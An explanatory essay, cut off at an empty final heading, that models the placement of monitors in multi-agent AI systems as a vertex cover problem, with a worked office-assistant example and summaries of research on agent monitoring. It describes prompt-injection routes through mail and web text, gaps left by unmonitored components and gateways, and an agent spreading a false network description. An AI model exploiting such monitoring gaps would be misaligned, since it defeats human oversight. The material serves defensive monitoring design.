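# Vertex covers and independent sets as a model for choosing which AI components to monitor

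## What vertex covers and independent sets say about monitoring

A vertex cover of a network is a set of its points that includes at least one end of every line. The idea comes from graph theory, the branch of mathematics that studies points and the lines between them, and it gives an exact form to the question of which components of an AI system to monitor so that every dangerous exchange between them is seen. Many AI systems now consist of several components that pass messages to one another, such as agents that run on language models, the tools they call, and the memory they share. Some of these exchanges can do harm, as when text from a hostile web page reaches a program that runs code. A monitor is a person or program that observes everything one component sends and receives, so it can catch a harmful exchange from either side.

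Monitoring every component would leave no dangerous exchange unobserved, but human reviewers must be paid, automated monitors that read each message add computing cost and delay, and every extra monitor reads more of people's mail and files. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a method for diagnosing failures in systems of several agents, selects a few observation points that fit a monitoring budget, because watching every output can be costly or unnecessary. It is meant to find which stage of a task introduced a fault, and some exchanges can go unobserved for that purpose. The vertex cover model is stricter, since it requires every dangerous exchange to be observed, with as few monitors as possible.

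### The example system

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, each of which joins two vertices. In the monitoring model, each vertex represents a component, and an edge, also called a risky edge, joins two components whose interaction could cause harm. Two components that exchange only harmless messages have no edge between them. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there.

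Consider an office assistant with eight components and nine risky edges: W–P, M–P, W–K, M–K, P–C, P–S, F–S, K–C and C–D.

| Component | Shares a risky edge with | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Web reader (W) | P, K | 2 |
| Mail reader (M) | P, K | 2 |
| Planner (P) | W, M, C, S | 4 |
| Memory (K) | W, M, C | 3 |
| File reader (F) | S | 1 |
| Code runner (C) | P, K, D | 3 |
| Mail sender (S) | P, F | 2 |
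| Deployer (D) | C | 1 |

The web reader and the mail reader bring in text that strangers wrote. That text can reach the planner directly or sit in memory until another component reads it. The assistant acts on the world through the code runner, the mail sender and the deployer (which puts finished code into service). A private file could leave by mail along the edge F–S.

Four monitors, on P, K, C and S, cover all nine edges. The monitor on P covers W–P, M–P, P–C and P–S. The one on K adds W–K, M–K and K–C, the one on S adds F–S, and the one on C adds C–D.

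Three monitors are not enough to cover every edge. The four edges W–K, M–P, F–S and C–D form a matching, meaning that no two of them share a component. Each monitor sits on one component and so covers at most one of these edges, which means three monitors leave at least one uncovered. The set {P, K, C, S} is therefore a minimum cover. Readers can check this from the four monitors and the four disjoint edges, without rerunning the search that produced them.

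It is one of five covers with four members. A cover of that size must take exactly one end of each of the four disjoint edges, which leaves sixteen combinations, and only these work: {P, K, C, S}, {P, K, C, F}, {P, K, D, S}, {P, K, D, F} and {W, M, C, S}. All five need the same number of monitors, so that number gives no reason to prefer one. An office that dislikes having a monitor read its private files would avoid the two that include F.

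When some monitors need more resources than others, one can weight each vertex accordingly and look for the cover with the smallest total weight, which may not be the one with the fewest vertices. *On Vertex Cover Problems in Distributed Systems* gives an example of a graph whose smallest cover has three vertices and a total weight of 23, while another cover has six vertices and a total weight of 19.

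Confusing a minimal cover with a minimum cover can lead to using more monitors than necessary. A cover is minimal if removing any member would leave an edge uncovered, but it may still be larger than a minimum cover. In the office assistant, {W, M, P, F, C} is minimal because removing W would leave W–K uncovered, removing M would leave M–K, removing P would leave P–S, removing F would leave F–S, and removing C would leave C–D. Yet it uses five monitors where four would be enough. The difference can be much larger. If one hub connects to 99 other components that have no risky edges among themselves, the hub alone is a minimal cover, and so is the set of all 99 other components.

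### The components left unwatched

With monitors on P, K, C and S, the unmonitored components are W, M, F and D. No risky edge joins any two of them, which makes them an independent set. The unmonitored components form an independent set whenever the monitors form a cover, because a risky edge between two unmonitored components would have no monitor on either end. Conversely, if no risky edge joins two unmonitored components, every risky edge has a monitor on at least one end, so the monitors form a cover.

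So choosing a cover also means choosing an independent set, and the smallest cover leaves the largest independent set. Their sizes always add up to the number of components. Here, each contains four of the eight components.

"Independent" means only that no edge joins any two components in the set. The web reader is probably the component of the assistant most exposed to attack, and it has no monitor only because both components it could harm have one.

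### Covering edges is not the same as covering components

A dominating set is a set of vertices such that every vertex either belongs to the set or has a neighbour in it. In monitoring terms, every component has a monitor or is adjacent to one that does. This is weaker than full coverage, because two adjacent components can both lack monitors.

Take three components with a risky edge between each pair, a triangle. A monitor on any one of them is next to both of the others, so a single vertex dominates the triangle. The edge between the other two goes unseen. A vertex cover of the triangle needs two monitors. (The triangle also marks a limit of the matching argument. Any two of its edges share a vertex, so its largest matching has one edge, and the matching alone proves only that a cover needs at least one monitor.)

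The same thing happens in the office assistant. Monitors on P, C and S form a dominating set because W and M are next to P, K and D are next to C, and F is next to S. This uses one fewer monitor than the minimum cover but leaves W–K and M–K uncovered, the two edges along which strangers' text gets into memory. Conversely, any vertex cover is also a dominating set as long as every component has at least one risky edge.

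People who work on AI agents do confuse vertex covers with dominating sets. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language-model agents can organise themselves when they can message only their neighbours. One task is to agree on a vertex cover, which the paper motivates by monitoring, since the cover can represent a set of monitor or gateway agents that stay aware of all interactions in the system. The formal definition and the instructions to the agents both describe a vertex cover, but a figure caption instead describes domination, with a group of coordinators such that each agent is a neighbour of at least one coordinator.

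One run in the paper shows the difference. Four agents, all running on OpenAI's o4-mini model, were in a graph with an edge between every pair, six in total. A cover of that graph needs three coordinators, since any two agents outside the cover would share an uncovered edge. After three rounds of messages, three of the agents had worked this out and agreed on a plan with three coordinators. Then the fourth, named Jeremy, sent the others a message that described the graph as a star with Jeremy at the centre and no other edges, and proposed Jeremy as sole coordinator. Two agents accepted. The last one rejected the proposal, but it wasn't a coordinator under the earlier plan either. Jeremy ended up as the only coordinator, with an edge to every other agent, but three of the six edges were uncovered. On a real star, Jeremy alone would have covered every edge, so the error was in the list of edges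 rather than the algorithm.

The benchmark also requires a minimal cover rather than a minimum one. Each coordinator must have at least one neighbour who is not a coordinator, and the wasteful five-monitor set {W, M, P, F, C} would pass that test.

### What "hard" means here

The office assistant has only 256 possible sets of monitors, so it is practical to try every one. Each additional component doubles the number of sets. With 60 components, a computer that checked a billion sets a second would take more than 36 years to try them all.

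Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. If the number of steps grows as the cube of the number of components, twice as many components take eight times as long. That growth is tolerable, but a running time that doubles with each added component is not.

Finding a minimum vertex cover is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are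 equivalent to this one, so a fast way to solve any of them would give a fast way to solve them all.

The Facebook search is the same problem as the monitoring problem. If we draw an edge between every two users who are *not* friends, a group of mutual friends is an independent set, and everyone outside the group is a vertex cover. We don't yet know whether a fast method exists, which is the P versus NP question.

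NP-hardness describes the problem over all graphs, so a particular system may still have a quick exact answer. The office assistant's can be worked out by hand. When an exact answer would take too long, an approximation algorithm can find a cover that may be somewhat larger than the minimum. Its approximation ratio is the largest factor by which the size of its cover can exceed the minimum. Simple, fast algorithms achieve a ratio of two for vertex cover, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof from September 2026 that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is itself NP-hard. For a small system, this guarantee may be too weak to be useful. For the office assistant, a ratio of two guarantees only that the cover will need at most eight monitors, which is one on every component.

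### Where the model came from

The monitoring question is older than AI agents and is a standard way to introduce vertex covers to students. *The Vertex Cover Problem*, a chapter of an algorithms textbook from Dalhousie University, opens with a computer network whose owner must observe every packet that crosses any link to protect the network against attacks. Putting a monitoring appliance on every node would work, but the appliances are "costly and intrusive", and each link needs one on at least one end, not both.

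Researchers have studied versions of this problem in real networks for at least 25 years. *Efficiently Monitoring Bandwidth and Latency in IP Networks* (2001) considers how a single operations centre can gather measurements from across a network while burdening the network as little as possible. Most of the resulting optimisation problems are NP-hard. In *Distributed Vertex Cover Algorithms for Wireless Sensor Networks*, Kavalci, Ural and Dagdeviren (2014) show a three-node cover and a two-node cover of the same small network, and prefer the smaller because power, memory and radio range are scarce in wireless sensor networks.

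*The K-observer problem in computer networks* (Acharya, Choi and colleagues, 2011) is probably the closest ancestor of the AI version. The problem is to find the smallest set of nodes that together see every message travelling at least a given number of hops, so that those nodes can detect attacks and discard attack messages. If the number is zero, every node must be an observer. If it is one, the problem is exactly minimum vertex cover. Larger numbers need fewer observers. With the number at two, the office assistant would need monitors only on the planner and the memory, because removing those two leaves only the edges F–S and C–D, and a message on either makes a single hop. Whether that is acceptable depends on what one hop can do, and in this system one hop can mail a private file to a stranger.

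### What the model assumes

In a computer network, the owner usually has a list of the links, and a packet looks much the same from both ends of a link. The vertex cover model assumes both of these conditions and adds others. Its conclusion that four monitors are enough for the office assistant depends on all of the following assumptions.

- All risky edges are known. If the file reader could also hand files to the deployer, F–D would be a tenth risky edge, with no monitor on either end.
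- Danger is pairwise. Every harm comes from an interaction between two components, and none needs three or more of them together.
- One watched end is enough. The monitor on the planner can recognise a hostile instruction from the web reader without having seen the page it came from.
- A monitor never misses. Under {P, K, C, S} six of the nine risky edges have a monitor on only one end, so on those edges there is nobody to catch a mistake.
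- The graph stays fixed. No agent starts another agent, and nobody connects a new tool, after the monitors are in place.

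## Drawing an AI system as a graph of risky interactions

Before looking for a small vertex cover, an analyst has to draw the graph by listing the system's components, listing the channels between them, and deciding which channels are risky. Each step involves judgement, so two reasonable graphs of the same system can lead to different numbers of monitors.

### Listing the components

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a graph of this kind to monitor systems of language-model agents. The vertices are agents and tools, and the edges are messages and tool calls. One of the paper's two case studies is an email assistant with seven vertices. Three are agents, which classify mail, summarise it and write replies. The other four are tools, including one that receives mail, one that sends it and one that looks up the user's calendar.

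Leaving out the tools can make a system look cheaper to monitor than it is. The other case study is Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft in which an orchestrator hands work to three agents that handle files, web pages and code. If only these four agents are vertices, the graph is a star, and a monitor on the orchestrator covers every channel. But each of the three workers also has a tool of its own. Once the tools are vertices, a minimum cover has three monitors, one on each worker, and the orchestrator can go without. Magentic-One also keeps a shared ledger that all four agents can use. Adding the ledger as a vertex raises the minimum to four, because the channel between the orchestrator and the ledger shares no component with the three channels between workers and tools. (These counts treat every channel as risky.)

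One can also leave a memory store out of the graph and draw an edge from each component that writes to the store to each component that reads from it. In the office assistant, W–C and M–C would then replace the three edges of the memory K, and monitors on P, C and S would be enough. This saves one monitor, but a stranger's text could sit in memory for weeks before the code runner read it and a monitor first checked it, whereas a monitor on K would check the text when it arrived.

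Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, use a smaller unit than the agent. Their graph has one vertex for each agent in each round of a discussion, and a message runs from its sender in one round to its receiver in the next. They use this graph to work out which agents drove the final answer:

1. A language model outside the system scores each message. The score is 1 if the message contributed to what the receiver wrote next, 0 if it contributed little and −1 if the receiver contradicted it.
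2. In the last round, each agent gets 1 if its answer matches the system's final answer and −1 if it doesn't.
3. The method then works backwards. For each message an agent sent, it multiplies the message's score by the receiver's score, and the average of these products is the sender's score for that round.
4. It averages each agent's scores over the rounds, flags any agent whose average is far from the others', and deletes that agent's messages.

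If an agent convinces one colleague and is contradicted by another, and both end up with the final answer, its score for that round is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. In a test with five GPT-4o agents answering multiple-choice questions, an attack cut accuracy from 88.4% to 76.3%, and the method brought it back to 85.4%. Across the experiments, the method identified malicious agents with an average accuracy above 90%.

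Wu and colleagues score every message, so they don't need a cover, but their choice of vertex would considerably change how much monitoring a cover requires. Suppose five agents all message one another over three rounds. With one vertex per agent, a cover needs four agents, and watching them for all three rounds takes 12 agent-rounds. With one vertex per agent per round, watching all five agents in the second round is enough, because every message either arrives in that round or leaves in it, so the total is five agent-rounds. This saving exists only if the agents speak in fixed rounds.

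### Listing the channels

The system's configuration is the obvious first place to look for channels between agents, though how much it shows depends on the framework, the software package developers use to build the system. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compares several frameworks. In LangGraph, the developer draws the permitted connections as a graph, so the list of channels already exists. In CrewAI, agents delegate work to one another while the system runs, according to written roles. In Concordia, a framework for social simulations, agents have no direct connections, and everything passes through a central "game master". Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor let an agent hand work to sub-agents and get results back, so the connections form a tree.

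He and his colleagues build a static graph of every interaction that each system's configuration allows, and a dynamic graph of the interactions that occur in a particular run. The static graph is a better basis for placing monitors because it includes channels that no past run has used.

Even the static graph may be incomplete. He and colleagues note that real systems often fail to enforce which agents may use which tools, so an agent may be able to call tools that aren't on its official list. Code that an agent runs can also open a channel that nobody configured. Both of the attack routes they list for Magentic-One end with a step from the code tool directly to another agent's tool, and none of the ordinary routes contain such a step.

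Messages and tool calls are the easiest channels to find because they leave a record of the sender and receiver. Shared files and memory take more care because two agents that never message each other can still pass text through a common folder. The graph then needs either a vertex for the folder or an edge between the agents.

### Deciding which channels are risky

Whether a channel is risky depends on what could travel along it and what the receiver could then do. In the office assistant, W–P is risky because a stranger's text reaches a component that sends instructions to others, and F–S is risky because a private file reaches a component that can send it out. If the deployer also reported back to the planner with a code that could only mean "done" or "failed", D–P would be a channel but probably not a risky edge, since the code can't carry an instruction. Direction affects whether a channel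 is risky, but it doesn't matter for the cover, because a monitor sees both what its component sends and what it receives.

One source of evidence is the design itself. He et al. have a language model read the configuration and draft a list of normal and abnormal behaviour for each agent, including routes that an attack might take. Security experts then correct the draft. For the email assistant, this produced two attack routes. In one, a hostile email passes from the mail listener to the classifier, then to the reply-writing agent, and then to the mail sender, so that false information goes out under the user's name. The other makes a detour to the calendar tool to steal private details. Together, the two routes use four channels, and monitors on the classifier and the reply-writing agent would cover all four.

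An ordinary automatic reply takes the same route as the false one, so blocking the channel would stop the assistant from doing its job. A monitor therefore has to judge each message by its content. The program detected both email attacks, but He and colleagues created the attack traces themselves and report no rates of missed attacks or false alarms. The case studies therefore provide little evidence of how complete such a list of routes would be elsewhere.

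Evidence can also come from experiments. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) rank a system's channels by how much damage corrupted messages on them would do, without using any record of attacks. Six of the eight measurements in their score come from the shape of the graph, such as the share of shortest routes that pass through a channel. For the other two, they measure how much accuracy on harmless tasks falls when they remove a channel or replace its messages with filler.

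They then corrupted messages to see where attacks succeeded. On average, the most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for more than half of the successful attacks. In a customer service system, the top tenth of channels in the MESA ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for a random tenth. These results are good evidence that channels differ a lot in risk and that a defender can partly predict which ones are riskier.

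An operator still has to choose a cutoff in the ranking, because the vertex cover model either includes a channel as an edge or leaves it out. If the operator of that customer service system had drawn only the top tenth of channels as risky edges, a vertex cover would have counted as full coverage even though about two thirds of the successful attacks ran along channels outside the graph. Li and colleagues also separate how much harm a channel could do from whether an attacker can reach it. Their score mainly estimates harm, so an operator who knows which components are open to strangers has to add that information separately.

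The MESA ranking can also conflict with the search for a small cover. Three of its measurements lower a channel's score when the components at its ends have many connections, on the grounds that a well-connected agent can compare a message with others. A monitor on a well-connected component covers many edges, but a critical channel between two components with few other connections may need its own monitor.

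### How the wiring sets the number of monitors

The arrangement of the risky edges determines the size of the minimum cover. Here are the sizes for some common arrangements in which every channel is risky.

| Arrangement | Monitors needed | With nine components |
|---|---|---|
| Star: one hub, and the others interact only with it | 1 | 1 |
| Chain of n components | n/2, rounded down | 4 |
| Ring of n components | n/2, rounded up | 5 |
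| All n components interact | n − 1 | 8 |
| Two sides, each component interacting with everything on the other side | size of the smaller side | 3 (for sides of 3 and 6) |
| Hierarchy: one head, managers below it, workers below each manager | number of managers | 2 (for 2 managers and 6 workers) |

In a chain, monitoring every second component, starting with the second, is enough. Fewer monitors would not be enough, because the edges between the first and second components, the third and fourth, and so on form a matching, and each edge in a matching needs its own monitor. A ring of n components has n edges and each monitor covers two of them, so at least half of the components need one. When every component interacts with every other, any two unmonitored components would share an uncovered edge, so all but one need a monitor.

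The two-sided arrangement could describe three agents that read text from outside and six tools that any of them can call. If one agent and one tool both lacked monitors, the edge between them would be uncovered. Either every agent or every tool must therefore have a monitor, and monitoring the agents takes three monitors instead of six. In the hierarchy, monitors on the managers cover the edges up to the head and down to the workers. Pairing each manager with one of its workers gives a matching, and each edge in a matching needs its own monitor, so fewer monitors wouldn't be enough.

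The number of edges is a poor guide to the number of monitors needed. With nine components, a star and a chain each have eight edges, but the star needs one monitor and the chain needs four.

### Gateways

Judging from the table, an operator could reduce the number of monitors by rewiring the system instead of searching for a better cover. Nine components that all interact have 36 risky edges and need eight monitors. If the operator closes all the direct channels and makes every component send its messages through a gateway, a new component that passes them on, the graph becomes a star with the gateway at its centre. A message from A to B then travels from A to the gateway and from there to B, so one monitor on the gateway covers both edges. For n components that all interact, the number of monitors falls from n − 1 to one.

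A single monitor must now read all the messages that still need to be read. If each pair exchanges one message, the gateway's monitor reads all 36, whereas each of the eight original monitors reads eight. The gateway's monitor also has access to every component's data, and if it misses something, there is no monitor at the other end to catch it.

The gateway becomes the most valuable target in the system. An attacker who controls it can read, change or invent any message, and if the gateway breaks down, no component can reach another. He et al. give a similar warning about orchestrators, which can usually reach every other agent, and suggest that designers restrict what an orchestrator may do in some situations.

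Delay is a more practical objection, but central routing need not be slow. Orogat and colleagues gave several frameworks a trivial question. Concordia, with its game master, took about 30.6 seconds, compared with half a second for a direct call to the same model. They also wrote a minimal system that routed everything through a central environment, which added only about 14 milliseconds to the model's response time. Concordia was slow because its game master makes extra model calls and does much other work. A gateway that calls a language model to inspect each message would add a similar delay.

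### What hubs imply in a deployed network

In some agent networks, nobody planned the connections as a whole. Calin (2026), in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, measured one such network on the Pilot Protocol, a system Calin also developed for addressing and encrypting messages between agents. On 11 February 2026, the network had 626 agents, mostly copies of the open-source agent OpenClaw. Two agents could communicate only after both had agreed to a trust link, and there were 1,567 such links between different agents.

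The network had hubs, but they had far too few links for a handful of monitors to cover the whole network. The best-connected agent had 39 links, and the top five together accounted for about 9% of all links. The ten best-connected agents had 237 links in total, and no other agent had more than 19. Monitors on those ten would leave at least 1,330 links uncovered, and covering the rest at no more than 19 links per monitor would take at least 70 more. The published figures therefore imply that covering every link takes at least 80 monitors.

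The true minimum is probably much larger, because the typical agent had about five links and the count of 80 assumes that no link has monitors on both ends. The minimum is at most 522, because the network fell into 104 separate groups (counting each of the 66 agents without links to others as a group), and one agent in each group can always go without a monitor. A trust link is only permission to communicate, so if many of the links carry nothing dangerous, the number of monitors needed could fall below 80.

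This is a single snapshot of one young network, and Calin couldn't distinguish agents that people had set up for testing from those that had joined by themselves. But it shows that a network can have well-connected agents and still be far from a star graph.

Because the messages are encrypted, only the two agents at the ends of a link can read them, while the network's relays can observe only their addresses, sizes and times. A monitor that needs to read the content must therefore sit on one of the two agents, as the vertex cover model assumes. A gateway would help only if the agents addressed their messages to it, so that it could decrypt and forward them.

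### Asking the agents to find the cover

In the AgentsNet benchmark, the agents have to choose the monitors themselves. Grötschla and colleagues used 27 graphs with 4, 8 or 16 agents. A third were small-world graphs (with tight local groups and a few shortcuts), a third were scale-free graphs (with hubs), and the rest linked agents that were close together on a plane. Each agent knew its neighbours' names and the total number of agents, but had to learn the rest of the graph by exchanging messages. All agents sent messages at the same time, for four, five or six rounds depending on the size of the graph. Each agent then said whether it was a coordinator, the benchmark's word for a member of the cover.

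A run counted as solved only if the coordinators formed a minimal vertex cover. (The scoring did not use the dominating set described in the figure caption.) The paper also gives a partial score, the share of edges covered multiplied by the share of coordinators with at least one non-coordinator neighbour. In the office assistant, {P, C, S} covers seven of the nine edges and would score 0.78. Monitoring all eight components would score zero, because no component would have an unmonitored neighbour.

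| Model | Solved runs | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.07 | 0.63 |

These results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of those in the table. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) returned to the task, but the strongest model it tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two papers therefore provide little evidence about what current models can do.

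The benchmark requires only a minimal cover, so a solved run can still use far too many monitors. In a 16-agent star, for example, it could use the 15 outer agents instead of the hub. An agent can check its own part in a minimal cover by asking whether all its neighbours are coordinators. It can't tell from their answers alone whether the cover is minimum, because that depends on the whole graph.

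Rachmut and colleagues tested both versions of the problem on 15 graphs of 16 agents. For the minimal version, they also wrote an ordinary program that goes through the components in order of priority and monitors a component only if a higher-priority neighbour has gone without a monitor. If the office assistant's planner goes first, its neighbours W, M, C and S get monitors, and the planner, K, F and D go without, which gives a minimum cover of four. If the memory, the mail sender and the deployer go first instead, the program monitors W, M, P, F and C, one more than the minimum. The office assistant has six minimal covers, and this is the only one that isn't minimum.

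The program solved every minimal-cover case. Giving the Gemini agents parts of the algorithm made no meaningful difference to how many they solved. On the minimum version, giving them complete pseudocode for an exhaustive search worked best, reducing the average error from 2.90 to 1.54 on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect. Giving them only a description of the same algorithm's helper functions raised the error to 4.23.

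Larger networks are harder and take more computation. When Grötschla and colleagues tried networks of 100 agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, almost no runs succeeded on any task. Orogat and colleagues report success scores between 0.80 and 0.85 for vertex cover with 100 agents on the same three kinds of graph, but their measure appears to give partial credit, so the two results may not conflict. They also describe the task as minimising a global objective, which would require a minimum cover, although the benchmark asks only for a minimal one. One attempt with 100 agents used between 6.5 and 20 million tokens (pieces of text the model processes), depending on the kind of graph.

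AgentsNet tests whether agents can coordinate when each sees only a small part of the network. An operator who has already drawn the graph can see the whole network. For sixteen components, an ordinary computer can check all 65,536 possible sets of monitors in under a second.

Letting the agents choose also creates a security risk. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents generally believe what their neighbours tell them about the network. Jeremy's false description of the graph as a star was apparently a mistake, but an attacker who controlled one agent could send the same message on purpose.

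## Finding the smallest set of monitors exactly

Finding a minimum vertex cover is NP-hard, but most graphs of AI systems are small enough, or have a simple enough structure, that computing an exact answer takes little time.

### Why the problem is NP-hard

In *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* (1972), Karp proved that 21 problems are NP-complete, meaning they are NP-hard and a proposed solution can be checked quickly. One of them is deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover with at most k vertices. Karp proved this problem hard by reduction from the clique problem, which is deciding whether a graph has a given number of vertices that are all connected to one another. Textbooks usually reduce from 3SAT instead.

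3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Each condition, called a clause, requires at least one of three literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, the clauses "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or z" both hold if x is true and y and z are false.

The proof turns any such formula into a graph.

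1. For each variable, draw two components, one for the variable and one for its negation, and join them.
2. For each clause, draw three components, one for each literal, and join them in a triangle.
3. Join each component in a triangle to the component from step 1 that stands for the same literal.

A formula with n variables and m clauses gives 2n + 3m components and n + 6m risky edges. The two clauses above, with three variables, give 12 components and 15 edges.

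Any cover of this graph needs at least n + 2m monitors, because each of the n pairs needs one, each of the m triangles needs two, and the pairs and triangles have no components in common. Suppose a cover uses exactly that many. It then includes one component from each pair, and setting the chosen literals to true gives an assignment. It also leaves out one component from each triangle. The edge from that component to its literal must therefore be monitored at the literal's end, so the literal is true and the clause holds.

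The argument also works in reverse. Given an assignment under which every clause holds, we monitor the true literal in each pair. In each triangle, we leave out one component whose literal is true and monitor the other two. In the example, we monitor x, "not y" and "not z" in the pairs, and leave out x in the first triangle and "not y" in the second. This gives n + 2m = 7 monitors, which cover all 15 edges.

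So the graph has a cover of size n + 2m exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A fast algorithm for minimum covers would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. But the proof uses graphs built to encode formulas, and the graph of an office assistant's components is unlikely to resemble them.

### Trees

A tree is a connected graph with no cycles, such as the graph of an agent that hands work to sub-agents, which hand parts of it to their own sub-agents. Every tree with an edge has a leaf, a component with only one risky edge. That edge needs a monitor on at least one end, and a monitor on the leaf's neighbour covers every edge that a monitor on the leaf would. An algorithm can therefore monitor the neighbour, delete it and its edges, and repeat with another leaf until no edges remain. This gives a minimum cover, even for a tree with millions of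 components.

The office assistant isn't a tree, because W, P, M and K form a ring, but the leaf rule still places two of the four monitors it needs. The file reader is a leaf, so its neighbour S gets a monitor. The deployer is a leaf, so C gets one. Only the four edges of the ring remain uncovered, and they need two monitors on opposite corners, either P and K or W and M.

The leaf rule preserves at least one minimum cover but not all of them. It misses the three that include F or D, which would matter to an office that already had a monitor on its deployer.

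### Two-sided graphs and König's theorem

A graph is two-sided, or bipartite, if its components can be split into two groups so that every risky edge joins a component in one group to a component in the other. We can test for this by placing any component on the left, its neighbours on the right, their neighbours on the left, and so on. If an edge joins two components on the same side, the graph isn't two-sided. All trees are two-sided, and so is the office assistant's graph, with P, K, F and D on one side and W, M, C and S on the other.

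A cover needs at least as many monitors as there are edges in the largest matching. By König's theorem (1931), the smallest cover of a two-sided graph has exactly that many. The office assistant has a matching of four edges, the most that eight components allow, so we know without searching for covers that its smallest cover has four monitors.

Finding a largest matching is fast. Suppose we start with P–C, F–S and W–K, which leaves M and D unmatched. The path M–P–C–D begins and ends at unmatched components, and its middle edge is in the matching. Replacing P–C with M–P and C–D adds one edge to the matching. When no such path remains, the matching is as large as possible.

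A largest matching can also be used to find a minimum cover. All eight components of the office assistant have a partner in the matching, so either side is a minimum cover. If the office removes its deployer, the largest matching has three edges, W–K, M–P and F–S, and C has no partner. Walks from C can cross to the other side along any edge but can return only along edges of the matching. They reach P and K, and from there M and W. The minimum cover consists of the components reached on the other side, P and K, and the components not reached on C's side, which here is only S.

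This method always works because it produces a cover no larger than the matching. Walks start from every unmatched component on one side, called the near side, and monitors go on the far-side components they reach and the near-side components they don't. Any edge from a reached near-side component leads to a reached far-side component, and any other edge has an unreached near-side end, so every edge has a monitor on at least one end. Each monitored component is matched, since reaching an unmatched one on the far side would give a path that enlarges the matching. No matching edge has monitors on both ends, because a walk that reaches its far end continues to its near end. There are therefore at most as many monitors as matching edges.

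The equality in König's theorem fails for a triangle, which needs two monitors although its largest matching has one edge. Any larger ring with an odd number of components also needs one more monitor than its largest matching has edges. In the office assistant, a risky edge between the planner and the memory would create a triangle with the web reader. Four monitors on P, K, C and S would still be enough, and the largest matching would still have four edges, but König's theorem would no longer guarantee that the two numbers are equal.

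### Branching on an edge

An operator with k monitors can use a search to check whether they are enough for a graph with no special structure. The search picks any uncovered edge. One of its ends must have a monitor, so the search tries each end in turn, with k − 1 monitors left for the rest of the graph. Each choice uses one monitor, so the search goes at most k levels deep and has at most 2^k branches. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, gives the running time as 2^k multiplied by a polynomial in the number of components.

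With three monitors for the office assistant, the search starts at the edge W–P. If P gets the first monitor, W–K is still uncovered. If K then gets the second, F–S and C–D remain, and the last monitor can cover only one of them. All eight branches of the search similarly end with an uncovered edge.

This method is useful because the number of components is no longer in the exponent. With 1,000 components and 20 monitors, there are more than 10^41 possible sets of monitors but only about a million branches.

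The search shrinks further if each step branches on a component with at least three uncovered edges instead of on a single edge. Either that component gets a monitor, or all its neighbours do, which uses at least three monitors. With k monitors, the number of branches grows as about 1.4656^k, or about 2,100 for 20 monitors. Once every component has at most two uncovered edges, only chains and rings are left, and those are easy to solve directly.

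Researchers have kept lowering the base with more detailed case analysis. *A Faster Algorithm for Vertex Cover Parameterized by Solution Size* (Harris and Narayanaswamy, 2024) reached 1.25284^k, improving on the 1.2738^k that had been the best for more than a decade. For 100 monitors, 2^100 is about 10^30, while 1.25284^100 is about six billion. Both figures leave out a polynomial factor, and a method with a smaller base isn't always faster in practice, since it may do much more work at each step.

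### Shrinking the graph first

Before branching, a program can often determine whether many of the components need monitors. If a component has more than k risky edges, any cover with k monitors must include it, because leaving it out would require monitors on all its neighbours, and there are more than k of them. The program gives that component a monitor, deletes it, lowers k by one and checks again.

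When the rule no longer applies, each component has at most k edges left, so k monitors can cover at most k^2 edges. If more than k^2 edges remain, the budget is too small. Otherwise, the program can drop the components without edges, which leaves at most k^2 + k components to search.

This rule shows that three monitors can't cover the office assistant. P has four edges, so it must have a monitor. Two monitors are left, and K still has three edges, so it must have one too. The last monitor can't cover both remaining edges, F–S and C–D, because they have no component in common.

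The rule works well when a few hubs have most of the links. It would do nothing in the network that Calin measured, because a cover there needs at least 80 monitors and no agent has more than 39 links.

A stronger reduction uses linear programming, a standard method for minimising a total under simple constraints. It assigns each component a number between 0 and 1, as if monitors could be fractional, and minimises the sum of these numbers while requiring the two ends of every risky edge to add up to at least 1. This takes polynomial time. Nemhauser and Trotter proved in 1975 that there is always an optimal solution using only 0, ½ and 1, and that some minimum cover includes every component assigned 1 and none assigned 0.

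We can prove the second part by adding all the 1s to any minimum cover and removing all the 0s. The result is still a cover because every neighbour of a 0 is a 1. It is also no larger than the original cover. If it had gained more components than it lost, we could slightly lower the number assigned to each component it gained and raise the number assigned to each one it lost by the same amount. All the constraints would still hold, but the total would be smaller, which is impossible because we started from the best solution.

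Only the components with value ½ are left to decide. If a cover with k monitors exists, the values add up to at most k, so at most 2k components can have the value ½. Placing 50 monitors among 10,000 components would require searching at most 100 of them.

The office assistant meets this limit exactly. Giving every component ½ totals four, the lowest possible because the matching has four edges, but it leaves all eight components undecided. Giving P, K, C and S a 1 and the others a 0 also totals four, and it solves the problem outright. Every two-sided graph has a best solution in whole numbers, but a triangle doesn't, because ½ on each component totals 1.5 and a real cover needs two monitors.

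### Integer programs and solver results

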